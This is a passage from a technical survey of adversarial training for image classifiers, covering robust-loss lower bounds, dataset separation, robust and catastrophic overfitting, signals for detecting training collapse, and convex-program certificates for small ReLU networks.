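Bhagoji and colleagues compared their bounds with the losses of adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks, using 5,000 training images from each of two classes. They let the attacker change each image by a Euclidean distance of up to ε and measured the loss with AutoAttack. The table gives the training losses on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing.

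| ε | Lower bound for any classifier | Ordinary labels | Softened labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6 | 0.305 | 0.349 | 0.326 |
| 5.0 | 0.401 | 0.451 | 0.419 |

According to the bound, almost nine tenths of the 0.451 loss is unavoidable. If the attack was nearly perfect, the model's robust loss is within 0.05 of the lowest that any classifier could achieve. Without the bound, 0.451 would look poor, since a model that ignores its input gets 0.69.

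The softened labels use the optimal classifier's probabilities, with a minimum for the correct class, instead of giving that class a probability of 1. Training on them lowered the loss by 0.02 to 0.03 with the same architecture. The runs with ordinary labels had therefore not reached the best weights, unless the attack understated the new losses by more than this improvement.

Larger networks did not reliably do better. At ε = 5.0, a ResNet-101 reached a robust training loss of 0.422, while the smaller ResNet-50 reached 0.387, which is below the lower bound of 0.401. If the bound and the measured loss refer to the same training data, the attack underestimated the worst-case loss by at least 0.014, possibly because AutoAttack searches for mistakes and need not keep raising the loss once it finds one. The true losses of the other networks may therefore also be higher than reported.

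Some runs failed so badly that the failure is clear without any calculation about the data. On MNIST at ε = 3.0, where the lower bound is still close to zero, a ResNet-18 with ReLU units had a training loss of 0.106. With three other activation functions, the losses were 0.704, 1.056 and 13.0. A model that ignores its input has a loss of 0.69, which is lower than all three, so the outer minimisation failed in each of those runs.

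With more classes, the gap to the bound was much larger. Dai and colleagues trained a large network on 3,000 CIFAR-10 images of planes, birds and ships using TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises changes in the output under attack. At an ε where the optimal error is near zero, the network's training error was about 0.6, little better than the 0.67 from always giving the same answer. Standard PGD training did worse. They also tried three network sizes, and the larger ones helped only at ε = 1.

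They tested one remedy suggested by the bound, leaving out the training examples that even the optimal classifier cannot get fully right. At ε = 3, this raised the error over the whole training set from 0.57 to 0.64, so those examples were not holding training back.

Dai and colleagues don't determine whether the cause is the network's limited capacity or the optimisation, because a bound over all classifiers can't distinguish between them.

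### Standard datasets are well separated

These experiments used large perturbations. For the two CIFAR-10 classes that Bhagoji and colleagues studied, the lower bound stays at zero until ε is about 4, whereas adversarial training on CIFAR-10 commonly limits perturbations to a Euclidean norm of about 0.5.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked for conflicts between the usual box-shaped perturbation sets. They measured the distance from each training image to the nearest one with a different label, defining distance as the largest difference in any coordinate. Two boxes overlap only if this distance is at most 2ε, so the last column of the table gives half the smallest distance.

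| Dataset | Usual ε | Smallest distance between classes | ε at which overlap begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| SVHN, photographs of house numbers | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet, nine broad classes | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

The figures for the last two datasets leave out a few faulty examples. SVHN, for instance, contains the same image twice, labelled 1 in one copy and 5 in the other. No classifier can get both right, but the pair adds only about 0.00002 to the lowest possible average loss over the 73,257 images.

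When the classes are separated, a classifier with almost no robust loss exists. Yang and colleagues construct one that assigns each input to the class with the nearest example. A perturbed CIFAR-10 image is at most 0.031 from its original and at least 0.212 − 0.031 = 0.181 from every training image of another class, so it is closer to its own class by at least 0.150. If each class's logit is −100 times the distance to its nearest example, the correct logit exceeds every other by at least 15, and the cross-entropy loss is below 0.000003. A ReLU network can compute these distances exactly, because absolute values and maxima are combinations of ReLUs. For a large enough ReLU network, R* without a weight penalty is therefore practically zero.

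Overlap between classes therefore cannot explain several of the failures described earlier. The small MNIST networks that predicted a single class were trained at ε = 0.3, where no two classes overlap. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* reported that training on CIFAR-10 stalls above about 16/255, but overlap begins only at about 27/255. Between those values, a high loss must come from limited capacity or failed optimisation. Overlap can explain a high loss for the ResNet-18 that stayed at chance accuracy with ε = 127/255, because a CIFAR-10 image is on average 0.479 from the nearest image of another class, less than half the distance the attacker could bridge.

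The nearest-example classifier has to store every training image, which for CIFAR-10 means over 150 million numbers. To test whether ordinary architectures could also classify images robustly, Yang and colleagues gave networks access to the test images during training. A wide residual network then classified 99.99% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly under attack. This is strong evidence that the architecture can represent a robust solution for that many images, but not proof, because the attack may have missed some damaging changes. The result doesn't measure performance on new images.

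Standard adversarial training of the same architecture, with normal access to the data, reached 93.5% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images under PGD-10 and 91.1% under a stronger attack that targets each wrong class in turn. So large networks come fairly close to fitting the training set robustly at the usual ε.

### How large the network may have to be

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that robust fitting can demand far more parameters than ordinary fitting. They measure robustness by the Lipschitz constant, the most that the output can change per unit of change in the input. With n training examples in d dimensions, a model with p parameters that fits noisy labels more closely than the noise level must have a Lipschitz constant of at least about

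√(nd/p)

up to logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on the noise and the quality of the fit. Ordinary fitting takes about n parameters, but keeping the Lipschitz constant near 1 takes about nd. For a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, that is 50,000 against 150 million.

The proof assumes that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions under which a smooth function has nearly the same value almost everywhere. A single function with Lipschitz constant L therefore has only about an e^(−d/L²) chance of matching a random label, and about an e^(−nd/L²) chance of matching all n. A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p distinguishable functions, so p must be at least about nd/L² for one of them to fit. This rearranges to the formula above.

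This does not give a lower bound on R* for a network trained on CIFAR-10. The theorem requires noise in the labels, because without it even a small model might contain a smooth function that fits perfectly. It also limits the slope everywhere, while the robust loss depends only on the network's outputs within ε of the training examples. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) shows that the result also depends on the assumption about the inputs, and that on general distributions a number of parameters proportional to n may be enough.

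Bubeck and Sellke nevertheless compare the law with the MNIST networks of Mądry and colleagues, in a discussion they call "highly speculative". The networks' robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million. The law gives 1 to 10 million, if d is an effective dimension of 15 to 150 instead of the 784 pixels. For ImageNet, the same reasoning gives 10 to 100 billion parameters, about a hundred times as many as the robust networks of the time had. But part of the jump on MNIST may be due to the optimiser, since Liu and colleagues trained some of the small networks successfully by raising ε gradually.

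The law also helps interpret the poor result on planes, birds and ships. With 3,000 images of 3,072 values each, nd is about 9 million, and the network that Dai and colleagues used has roughly 36 million parameters. Its training error of 0.6 is therefore unlikely to come from a simple shortage of parameters, and more likely to come from failed optimisation. Only an upper bound on R* for that architecture, of the kind that convex programs provide for some small networks, could settle the question.

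Experiments on scale mostly measure robustness on new data, so they provide only indirect evidence about R*. According to *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026), larger, carefully designed networks typically achieve substantially higher robust accuracy than compact ones under the same training protocol. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) finds that each tenfold increase in parameters lowers the average success rate of attacks by about 13 percentage points. That average covers random perturbations, masks and image corruptions, which are much weaker than a worst-case search.

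*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) studies spam-detecting language models of several sizes. It measures how much computation adversarial training needs before a gradient-guided attack on the text succeeds less than 10% of the time. The computation needed grows with roughly the 0.6th power of model size, so a model ten times larger needs about four times as much. But when training used a weaker attack that tries random tokens, no model reached the target, so greater capacity did not make up for a poor inner maximisation.

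### When a lower training loss means less robustness

A run can also keep lowering the robust training loss while the network becomes less robust. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that after a certain point in training, the robust loss keeps falling on the training set but rises on test images, which they called robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10, the test error under PGD-10 was lowest, at 43.2%, shortly after the first learning rate cut at epoch 100, and had risen to 51.4% by epoch 200.

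| Dataset | ε | Lowest robust test error | Final robust test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

The ImageNet results fluctuated widely between epochs, but the other final figures are stable to within half a percentage point. The error on unaltered CIFAR-10 test images fell from 13.9% to 13.4% over the same period, so ordinary test accuracy did not reveal the problem.

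In robust overfitting, unlike catastrophic overfitting, the network resists the attack on the training images. Rice and colleagues point out that you therefore can't detect robust overfitting from those images, though you can from held-out ones. For a smaller network, they set aside 1,000 training images and kept the weights that did best on them. These weights had 46.9% robust test error, almost the same as the 46.7% of the best weights from the whole run.

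With early stopping, plain PGD training reached 42.3% error under the attack used to evaluate TRADES, slightly better than the 43.4% published for TRADES. Penalties on the weights and two common ways of altering the training images, each used alone, did no better than early stopping. Only extra unlabelled images, combined with early stopping, improved the result significantly, to 40.2% on the smaller network. Larger networks were more robust on test images but still overfitted.

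The separation of the data helps explain how a network can fit the training set robustly without learning much that generalises. When Yang and colleagues gave the CIFAR-10 images random labels, the smallest distance between images with different labels was still 0.125, twice the distance that perturbations of the usual size ε can close. A large enough network could therefore reach almost zero robust training loss even on random labels. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still describes robust overfitting as a central failure mode, and lists memorisation and sharp loss surfaces among the suspected causes.

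A lower bound of zero on the training set is also weak evidence about the lowest loss possible on the full population of images. Bhagoji and colleagues compared the sample bound with the population's lowest loss on artificial data from overlapping Gaussian distributions, for which they could compute the population value exactly. The bound from a finite sample was too low, and the error grew with the dimension, because sampled points in many dimensions are far apart even when the distributions overlap.

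Making optimisation harder can even improve robustness. Yang and colleagues added dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, to a TRADES run on SVHN. Accuracy under attack fell from 87.7% to 70.3% on the training images but rose from 54.4% to 62.4% on the test images.

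## Whether monitoring catches a collapse in time

On the standard image datasets, the data-based lower bound on the robust loss is zero at the usual ε, so it can't reveal a weak attack. Detecting an attack that stops working partway through a run therefore requires other measurements. Researchers have studied these mainly in catastrophic overfitting, where a network suddenly becomes vulnerable to multi-step attacks but remains robust to the single-step attack used in training.

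### How single-step training fails

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named catastrophic overfitting in *Fast is better than free*. They wanted to reduce the computation needed for adversarial training by replacing PGD with FGSM, which most researchers had dismissed as too weak. They found that starting FGSM from a random point in the box often made it work. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, tested with 50 steps of PGD and ten restarts.

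| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

The two failures have some of the highest clean accuracies in the table, so clean accuracy can't be used to detect them. The successes are real, at least on small networks. On MNIST, an exact verifier proved 96.8% of test images robust at ε = 0.1 for an FGSM-trained network and 96.7% for a PGD-trained one.

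In the failed runs, accuracy under PGD dropped to zero within a couple of epochs, even on the training images. Wong and colleagues detect this by running five steps of PGD on a single batch of 128 training images at the end of each epoch. An epoch of FGSM training on CIFAR-10 requires two gradients for each of 391 batches, so the check adds less than 1% to the computation. An accuracy of 40% measured on 128 images has a standard error of about four percentage points, so one batch is enough to show a fall to zero clearly.

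The check limits the damage but gives no advance warning. When Wong and colleagues stopped the first run in the table at the collapse and kept the earlier weights, accuracy under PGD was 38.86%, but clean accuracy was only 71.14%. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) describes a less drastic response, in which training switches to PGD for a few batches whenever a collapse occurs and then returns to FGSM. The network collapsed and recovered several times and ended up robust, whereas ordinary training with random starts collapsed after about 15,000 batches.

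Training can still collapse after a long healthy period. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), random starts only delayed the collapse from the 20th epoch to the 70th.

### Gradients that stop agreeing

*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) argues that a random start helps mainly by making the perturbation shorter, which keeps FGSM's linear approximation more accurate. Wong and colleagues had thought it helped by making the perturbations more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing every PGD perturbation to a corner of the box, which removed the variety, and robust accuracy was 50.6%, against 50.5% for ordinary PGD training. Plain FGSM with a step of 7/255, which produces perturbations of about the same length as the recommended random-start version, did almost equally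 well (45.4% against 45.6%, both with early stopping).

To measure how linear the loss is, they compare its gradient at an input with its gradient at a random point η in the surrounding box:

gradient alignment = average of cos( ∇ₓL(θ, x, y), ∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y) )

If the gradient is the same throughout the box, the alignment is 1 and FGSM finds the exact worst case. If gradients at nearby points are unrelated, the alignment is about zero.

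In their FGSM run on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the average loss under PGD was at most 1.05 times the loss under FGSM until around epoch 23. Then, within one epoch, gradient alignment dropped from 0.95 to 0.05, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to zero, and accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. The loss curves show the gap between PGD and FGSM opening, but at this time scale it opens at the same time as the collapse.

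A network with a single layer of four filters failed in the same way because one filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplifies noise. On a clean image, most of that filter's ReLU units were off, but slight noise switched on nearly half of them. For a single filter whose output weights all have the same size, the alignment is the number of units that are on in both images, divided by the square root of the product of the numbers on in each image. If 2 of 100 units are on in the clean image, and those 2 and 48 others are on in the noisy one, the alignment is 2/√(2 × 50) = 0.2. Setting the edge detector to zero raised the network's alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not find individual filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks.

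GradAlign is meant to prevent collapse by adding a penalty proportional to one minus the gradient alignment. Training takes about three times as long as with FGSM alone, because each update has to differentiate through an input gradient. At ε = 8/255, GradAlign reached 47.6% accuracy under PGD, compared with 50.0% for PGD-10 training. At 16/255 it reached 28.9%, compared with 33.2% for PGD-10 and zero for FGSM, with or without random starts. Training with two steps of PGD averaged only 9.9% at 16/255, with a standard deviation of 14.0 points between runs, so collapse isn't confined to training with single-step attacks.

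The GradAlign penalty may not be reliable at large ε. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that training with GradAlign collapsed in all three of their runs at ε = 16/255. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also saw collapses when the penalty was too weak, so a difference in settings may explain why the two papers' results conflict.

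A sudden drop in alignment is a stronger warning sign than a slow decline. On ImageNet at ε = 2/255 and 4/255, alignment decreased gradually during FGSM training and no collapse followed.

### A signal from gradients already computed

Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, made the measurement with almost no extra computation. They track PertAlign, the cosine similarity between the input gradients at the attack's starting point and at the perturbed input. The attack already computes the first gradient, and the weight update yields the second if backpropagation continues one layer further, to the input. They show that, for small steps, one minus PertAlign grows with the square of the step size and with how sharply the gradient turns along the step.

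In one FGSM run, PertAlign and gradient alignment both began to fall at batch 3,775, and the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged around batch 3,825. Three other proposed signals, including the share of perturbed examples with a lower loss than the originals, reacted later. Fifty batches is too little warning for a person to act on, but software can use it. The SORA training method automatically shortens the attack's steps when the loss starts to bend.

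Teymourian and colleagues also ran FGSM at various perturbation sizes ε on a collapsed network trained at 8/255. Accuracy was low at 2/255 but high at 6/255 because the network had adapted to particular step sizes, which they call epsilon overfitting. True robust accuracy can't rise with ε, so one extra FGSM evaluation at a smaller ε can expose a collapse of this kind.

### The collapse in slow motion

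Most training logs record results only once per epoch, which is too infrequent to show how the collapse unfolds. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) trained a ResNet-18 with plain FGSM on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 and saved the weights every 100 batches, and more often around the collapse. Pan also saved an exponential moving average of the weights, which moves 0.05% of the way towards the current weights after each batch.

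The collapse came between epochs 19 and 21 in all three runs, which used different random seeds. Over one 100-batch interval, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the training attack's direction and PGD's fell from 0.82 to zero. Recordings every 25 batches showed that the steep part of the fall lasted only 75 batches.

The averaged weights kept 44–46% accuracy under PGD-10 throughout. This is partly because the average lags behind the current weights, since the latest 100 batches contribute only about 5% of it. But delay alone doesn't as easily explain the published training curves of 11 CIFAR-10 runs that collapsed. In four of those runs the averaged weights collapsed 6 to 24 epochs later, and in the other seven they never did.

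Pan then measured what lies between the averaged weights w̄ and the current weights w, by evaluating networks along the straight line

w(t) = w̄ + t(w − w̄), with t from 0 to 1

and running the training attack afresh at each point. Pan did this for 12 pairs of weights, six from before the collapse and six from after it. The training objective stayed within ±7.5% of its level on every path. On the six paths after the collapse, accuracy under PGD-10 fell by 69–77% of its starting value, mostly in the last part of the path.

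Along these paths, the attack loss hardly changes while the true loss rises steeply. The inner and outer gaps therefore grow together and nearly cancel, as they did in the two-neuron network. Pan concludes that the training loss has almost no gradient that would move the weights back.

The path may be less flat than the 7.5% variation makes it seem. Pan's training uses label smoothing, which sets the target probability for the correct class well below 1. At the smoothing strength of 0.4, no prediction can have a loss below 1.4, and a model that ignores its input has a loss of 2.3. If the measured objective includes the smoothing, a variation of 7.5% covers between an eighth and a fifth of the range between those two losses. The attack loss can also improve substantially once the collapse is complete, as shown by the jump in FGSM accuracy to 86.7% in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's run.

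### The warning that epoch-level logs miss

Before robustness fell, the cosine between the two attack directions declined from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches. The decline appeared in all three seeds, but it fits within a single epoch, so a log with one entry per epoch can miss it. Pan tried several statistics on epoch-level logs, and they gave a warning in only 3 of 11 collapses. The gap between FGSM and PGD accuracy was no better as a warning, because gaps of 15 points also occur in healthy runs.

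A rise in the variance of the cosine may be an earlier sign. In two seeds, the variance rose 150- to 280-fold over the 3,000 batches before the collapse. This would leave far more time to react, but two runs are too few to show how often it would raise a false alarm.

Images also become vulnerable at different times. About 16% of the initially robust images became vulnerable at least 100 batches before the median image, and these tended to be images that the network had classified with a small margin before the collapse. The order in which images became vulnerable was moderately similar in a second training run (a rank correlation of 0.48). But tracking only the low-margin images gave no earlier warning than tracking the average.

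Monitoring with a weak attack can make a collapse look like an improvement. After the collapse, robust accuracy measured with a PGD attack of three steps of 2/255 had risen to 86%, while PGD-10 broke the network. Three such steps can move a pixel by at most 6/255 from where the attack starts, so they can't cross the full allowed range.

### Resetting the weights to their average

Pan uses the averaged weights to repair a run. After each epoch, a program measures accuracy under PGD-10 on 1,000 held-out images. If accuracy is more than 8 percentage points below the best value so far, the program replaces the current weights with the average. It then waits at least three epochs before another reset and allows at most five resets in a run. The measurement requires no extra computation if researchers already use it to choose which weights to keep.

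Over 600 epochs of healthy training, accuracy never dropped more than 6.5 points below its best. The first abnormal epoch of every observed collapse brought a drop of at least 9.6 points, so the threshold lies between these two figures.

Pan combined the reset with a single-step method that also penalises differences between the logits for clean and perturbed images. Two of four CIFAR-10 seeds collapsed without the reset and ended with about 7.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, while all four reached between 50.2% and 50.6% with it. Multi-step PGD training with averaged weights reached 50.5% but took roughly twice the computation.

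This comparison overstates the evidence for the reset, which was triggered in only one of the four runs. Two seeds had collapsed when the reset was unavailable, but one of them finished normally with it available and never triggered it. Pan notes that even adding measurements to a run changes its random numbers and therefore which seeds collapse. Four runs without a collapse are also compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%.

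A controlled comparison of two runs, identical through epoch 18, provides better evidence. With a threshold of 8 points, the reset came at the first abnormal epoch and the run finished at 50.6%. With a threshold of 10, the reset came one epoch later, when the averaged weights had already deteriorated, and the run finished at 7.9%. Resetting the same seed at epoch 18 without monitoring gave 50.0%, so the averaged weights can rescue a run if the reset comes in time.

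The method fails when the averaged weights it resets to are not robust themselves. With plain FGSM training, the average gradually follows the current weights away from the robust region, and the run with resets reached only 38.3%. Without a limit on resets, the program triggered 68 in 100 epochs.

Monitoring also fails when the held-out images don't reveal the collapse. One run ended with 59.2% accuracy under PGD-10 on those images and a healthy cosine of 0.85, but only 25.6% accuracy under 50-step PGD on the test images and 7.6% under AutoAttack. Pan attributes this gap to memorisation of the validation distribution. But the attack changed as well as the images, so gradient masking that defeats PGD-10 could also be responsible.

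### A shortcut that resembles a backdoor

Zhao and colleagues offer another explanation, that the network learns a backdoor during the collapse. A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a network give a particular answer when a certain pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its perturbation, so the perturbation can carry information about that label and act as the trigger. The network can then learn to infer the label from the perturbation instead of becoming robust to it.

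Zhao and colleagues examined FGSM perturbations for each class on CIFAR-10 at ε = 16/255. In a stable network, the patterns differed clearly between classes. After the collapse, the patterns overlapped almost completely, which the researchers interpret as a sign that a separate pathway for perturbations had come to dominate the gradients. They believe a small class-specific trigger remains within the shared pattern.

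To test this, they added a penalty that pushes each perturbation away from the average pattern for its class. With the penalty, training with FGSM from random starts ended with 21.0% accuracy under 50 steps of PGD, instead of zero. This supports the explanation, although the penalty could also help by making the perturbations more varied.

Collapsed networks also contained some weights unusually far from their layer's average. Penalising such outliers prevented the collapse in all three runs. Fine-tuning a collapsed network on clean images for one epoch removed the problem, but it tended to return when adversarial training resumed.

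The studies differ on how concentrated the damage is. One filter accounted for most of it in the four-filter network, and Zhao and colleagues suspect a limited set of outlying weights. Pan reset the most-changed parts of a collapsed ResNet-18, about a fifth of the total, to their healthy values, but accuracy under PGD-10 rose only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% for the healthy network. Watching a few weights is therefore unlikely to detect collapse reliably in deep networks.

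### When the multi-step attack is also wrong

Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) found in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* that PGD-10, which most of these checks treat as the reliable measurement, can also fail. They trained with ten attack steps, but the attack in TRADES maximises the change in the network's output. A weight β sets how heavily training penalises that change.

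The table compares two training runs of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, both with β = 3 and batches of 256. The runs differed only in their random seed.

| Run | Clean | PGD-10 | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.6% | 24.4% | 24.3% | 20.3% |
| Unstable | 55.9% | 28.7% | 12.2% | 10.4% |

The unstable network looks better under PGD-10, but its accuracy under AutoAttack is only half as high. Square Attack lowers its accuracy far more than PGD-10 does, which is a clear sign of gradient masking.

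Li and colleagues counted a run as unstable if accuracy under PGD-10 exceeded accuracy under Square Attack by at least 8 points. Seven of ten seeds were unstable. With batches of 128 all ten were, and with batches of 512 none were. Raising β to 6 at the original batch size also reduced the count to zero. Instability was rarer on CIFAR-10, occurring in one of six runs at β = 1 and in none at β = 3.

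Two other measurements revealed the instability. They were FOSC, the score for unfinished attacks, and step similarity, the cosine between the signs of the gradient at different steps of the same attack. If no gradient coordinate is zero, step similarity is one minus twice the share of signs that flipped, so a value of 0.2 means that 40% flipped. In an unstable run, FOSC rose sharply and step similarity fell sharply within the same epoch, while accuracy under PGD-10 changed only slightly.

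In some epochs of the ordinary training log, accuracy was also higher on perturbed training images than on clean ones. This was a clue that the attack was weak, because a perfect attack can always leave an image unchanged and so would never raise accuracy.

Some runs recovered without intervention after an unusually large weight update. To imitate this, Li and colleagues add random noise to the images in the first ten batches of an epoch if FOSC exceeded a threshold in the previous epoch. They also don't save weights from epochs with high FOSC. On the seeds that had been unstable, average accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 12.9% to 20.0%, about the same as in regular runs, while accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 27.6% to 24.5%.

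### Comparing the signals

The signals in the table all concern the inner gap, not the outer gap, so a run can pass every check and still end far from the best weights.

| Signal | Extra cost | What it shows about the inner gap | When it moved | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under the training attack exceeds clean accuracy | None | The attack missed mistakes | During or after the failure | A collapsed network can still score lower under FGSM than on clean images |
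| Five-step PGD on one batch per epoch | Under 1% of FGSM training | A large drop relative to FGSM reveals a gap | At the first check after the collapse | Too few or too small steps can show rising robustness |
| PGD-10 on held-out images | None if already used to choose weights | Same, with less noise | At the first abnormal epoch | Missed one collapse in Pan's runs and the instability in TRADES |
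| Gradient alignment | One more gradient per reading; about triples training time as a penalty | The loss is bending, so FGSM may fail | About 50 batches before accuracies diverged | Can decline slowly in healthy runs |
| PertAlign | Almost none | The loss is bending along the attack's path | About 50 batches before accuracies diverged | Compares only two points, so it can miss bends elsewhere |
| Cosine between training-attack and PGD directions | A multi-step attack per reading | The training attack is going the wrong way | Over the 200–300 batches before the collapse | Stayed at 0.85 in one collapsed run |
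| FOSC | At most one more gradient after the attack | The attack stopped before reaching a local maximum | In the epoch when TRADES became unstable | Close to zero if gradients vanish or the network is overconfident |
| Step similarity | None beyond the attack's own gradients | The gradient keeps changing direction during the attack | In the same epoch as FOSC | Can be high when the attack climbs steadily to a low maximum |

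## What the convex certificate proves and how far it extends

Showing that a training run ended with poor weights requires proving that better ones exist. Bai and colleagues did this for a small image task by solving the convex program used in place of adversarial training for a two-layer ReLU network.

### A proven failure on birds and ships

The experiment used 600 CIFAR-10 photographs of birds and ships, each shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels in three colours (147 numbers), with ε = 10/255. The convex program used 36 activation patterns, so the network recovered from it had at most 72 neurons. The networks trained by gradient descent had 72. The PGD attack took 40 steps of size ε/30. The table gives averages over seven runs. The objective is the hinge loss on the training images plus a small penalty on the weights, and the accuracies are for test images.

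| Training method | Objective | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, no attack | 0.3146 | 79.56% | 45.60% | 108 |
| Gradient descent with FGSM | 0.8370 | 75.30% | 60.99% | 155 |
| Gradient descent with PGD | 0.8220 | 76.56% | 62.44% | 1,764 |
| Convex program, no attack | 0.0069 | 81.01% | 0.36% | 38 |
| Convex program, adversarial | 0.6511 | 78.36% | 66.81% | 1,544 |

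The adversarial program's objective is the exact robust loss of a real network with the same architecture, so the optimal robust loss R* is at most 0.6511. PGD training ended at a loss of 0.8220, and the true robust loss of its weights is at least that high. On average, those weights were therefore at least 0.17 above the optimum.

The result also holds for each individual run. The standard deviations were 0.004 for PGD training and 0.007 for the convex program. With seven runs, no value can be more than about 2.45 standard deviations from the mean, so every PGD run ended above 0.81 and every convex run below 0.67. Each PGD run's loss was therefore at least 0.14 too high. A network that ignores its input has a hinge loss of 1, so PGD training achieved only about half of the reduction that the convex program proved possible.

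It is less clear how far this result applies to adversarial training in general. The outer failure was even larger without any attack, when gradient descent ended at 0.3146 and the convex program at 0.0069. Gradient descent was therefore already doing badly on this task before an attacker made it harder. Other settings might have helped, and the proof covers only Bai and colleagues' runs.

The two rows for training without an attack also show that optimising the non-adversarial objective more thoroughly can make a network less robust. The convex program had the highest clean accuracy, but PGD reduced its accuracy to almost zero, while the less thoroughly optimised network kept 45.60%.

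Bai and colleagues also tried two older certified training methods on the same images. The linear programming method reached 58.65% accuracy under PGD and the semidefinite programming method reached 40.45%, both below ordinary PGD training.

### Why 0.6511 may not be the optimum

The value 0.6511 is only an upper bound. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions on the patterns exclude some networks, and the experiment used only a small sample of the possible patterns.

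The certificate proves that PGD training failed, but it doesn't show that the convex program succeeded, because the experiment provides almost no lower bound on R* to compare with 0.6511. The lowest possible loss on the unaltered images is a lower bound on R*, but the convex program reduced that loss to 0.0069, and more patterns might have reduced it further. From these results alone, R* could be anywhere between about zero and 0.6511.

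### How a larger ε weakens the bound

The condition on the patterns, |xₖᵀv| ≥ ε‖v‖₁ for every training input xₖ, becomes stricter as ε rises, and each training image adds one condition per neuron. All-zero weights always satisfy these conditions, so with the hinge loss the program's optimum is at most 1, the loss of a network that outputs zero for every input.

A small increase in ε can make the bound useless. In the earlier example with training inputs at 1 and −0.4, neither box extends across zero at ε = 0.4, so the program excludes no network and finds the exact optimum of 0.667. At ε = 0.41, the second box crosses zero, only the all-zero network remains, and the bound jumps to 1. The true optimum has hardly changed, since a single neuron with a slope of 1.69 has a robust loss of 0.678.

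Kuelbs and colleagues' exact program for polynomial activations doesn't have this defect. On a set of breast cancer records, they allowed changes of Euclidean length up to r. At r = 1.5, the network classified 99.3% of unaltered test records correctly. Under FGSM with ε = 0.9, it classified 76.4% correctly, compared with 15.0% for a network trained without an attacker. When r rose above about 2.3, the network predicted the majority class for every record, which they attribute to overlapping perturbation sets. Because their program is exact, no network of this type had a lower penalised loss than this one. The same predictions from the ReLU program could be due to its conditions alone.

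### Thirty-six patterns out of 10¹⁴³

The counting formula allows up to about 3 × 10¹⁴³ activation patterns for 600 images in 147 dimensions. Bai and colleagues sampled patterns by drawing random weight vectors and recording which images, original or randomly perturbed, would activate a neuron with those weights. Leaving out a pattern only sets its vectors in the convex program to zero, so the program still gives a valid upper bound.

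To justify sampling, Bai and colleagues proved a theorem with two chosen probabilities, ψ and ξ. Suppose there are n training examples and the sample contains at least

(n + 1)/(ψξ) − 1

patterns. Then, with probability at least 1 − ξ, the sample is one for which a further random pattern has at most a ψ chance of lowering the optimum. With n = 600 and both probabilities set to 0.1, this takes about 60,000 patterns. With 36 patterns, ψξ would have to be about 16, which is impossible for a product of two probabilities, so the theorem gives no guarantee for the CIFAR-10 experiment. They acknowledge that it applies only when there are at least as many patterns as training examples.

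Even with enough patterns, the theorem doesn't directly bound the distance to the optimum. Suppose one pattern would halve the loss, but a random draw produces it only once in 100,000 times. If the sample misses that pattern, the next draw will almost certainly not help, even though the sampled optimum is twice the true one. Bai and colleagues acknowledge this limit, but argue that applying the theorem repeatedly shows that many further patterns are also unlikely to help, so the trained network is nearly optimal. However, the guarantee weakens with each additional draw and becomes vacuous after 1/ψ draws.

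Their other reply is that small samples work well in practice. On 40 random points in the plane, they increased the sample from 4 to 2,048 patterns, with 15 runs at each size. From 128 patterns on, the loss was consistently low and adding more patterns hardly reduced it. However, their larger samples may have included most of the possible patterns. They compare 128 with a loose upper limit of 11,239, but the exact maximum is 80, or 1,562 if the neurons have bias terms. The CIFAR-10 result is better evidence for sampling, because a tiny fraction of the patterns was enough to beat PGD training.

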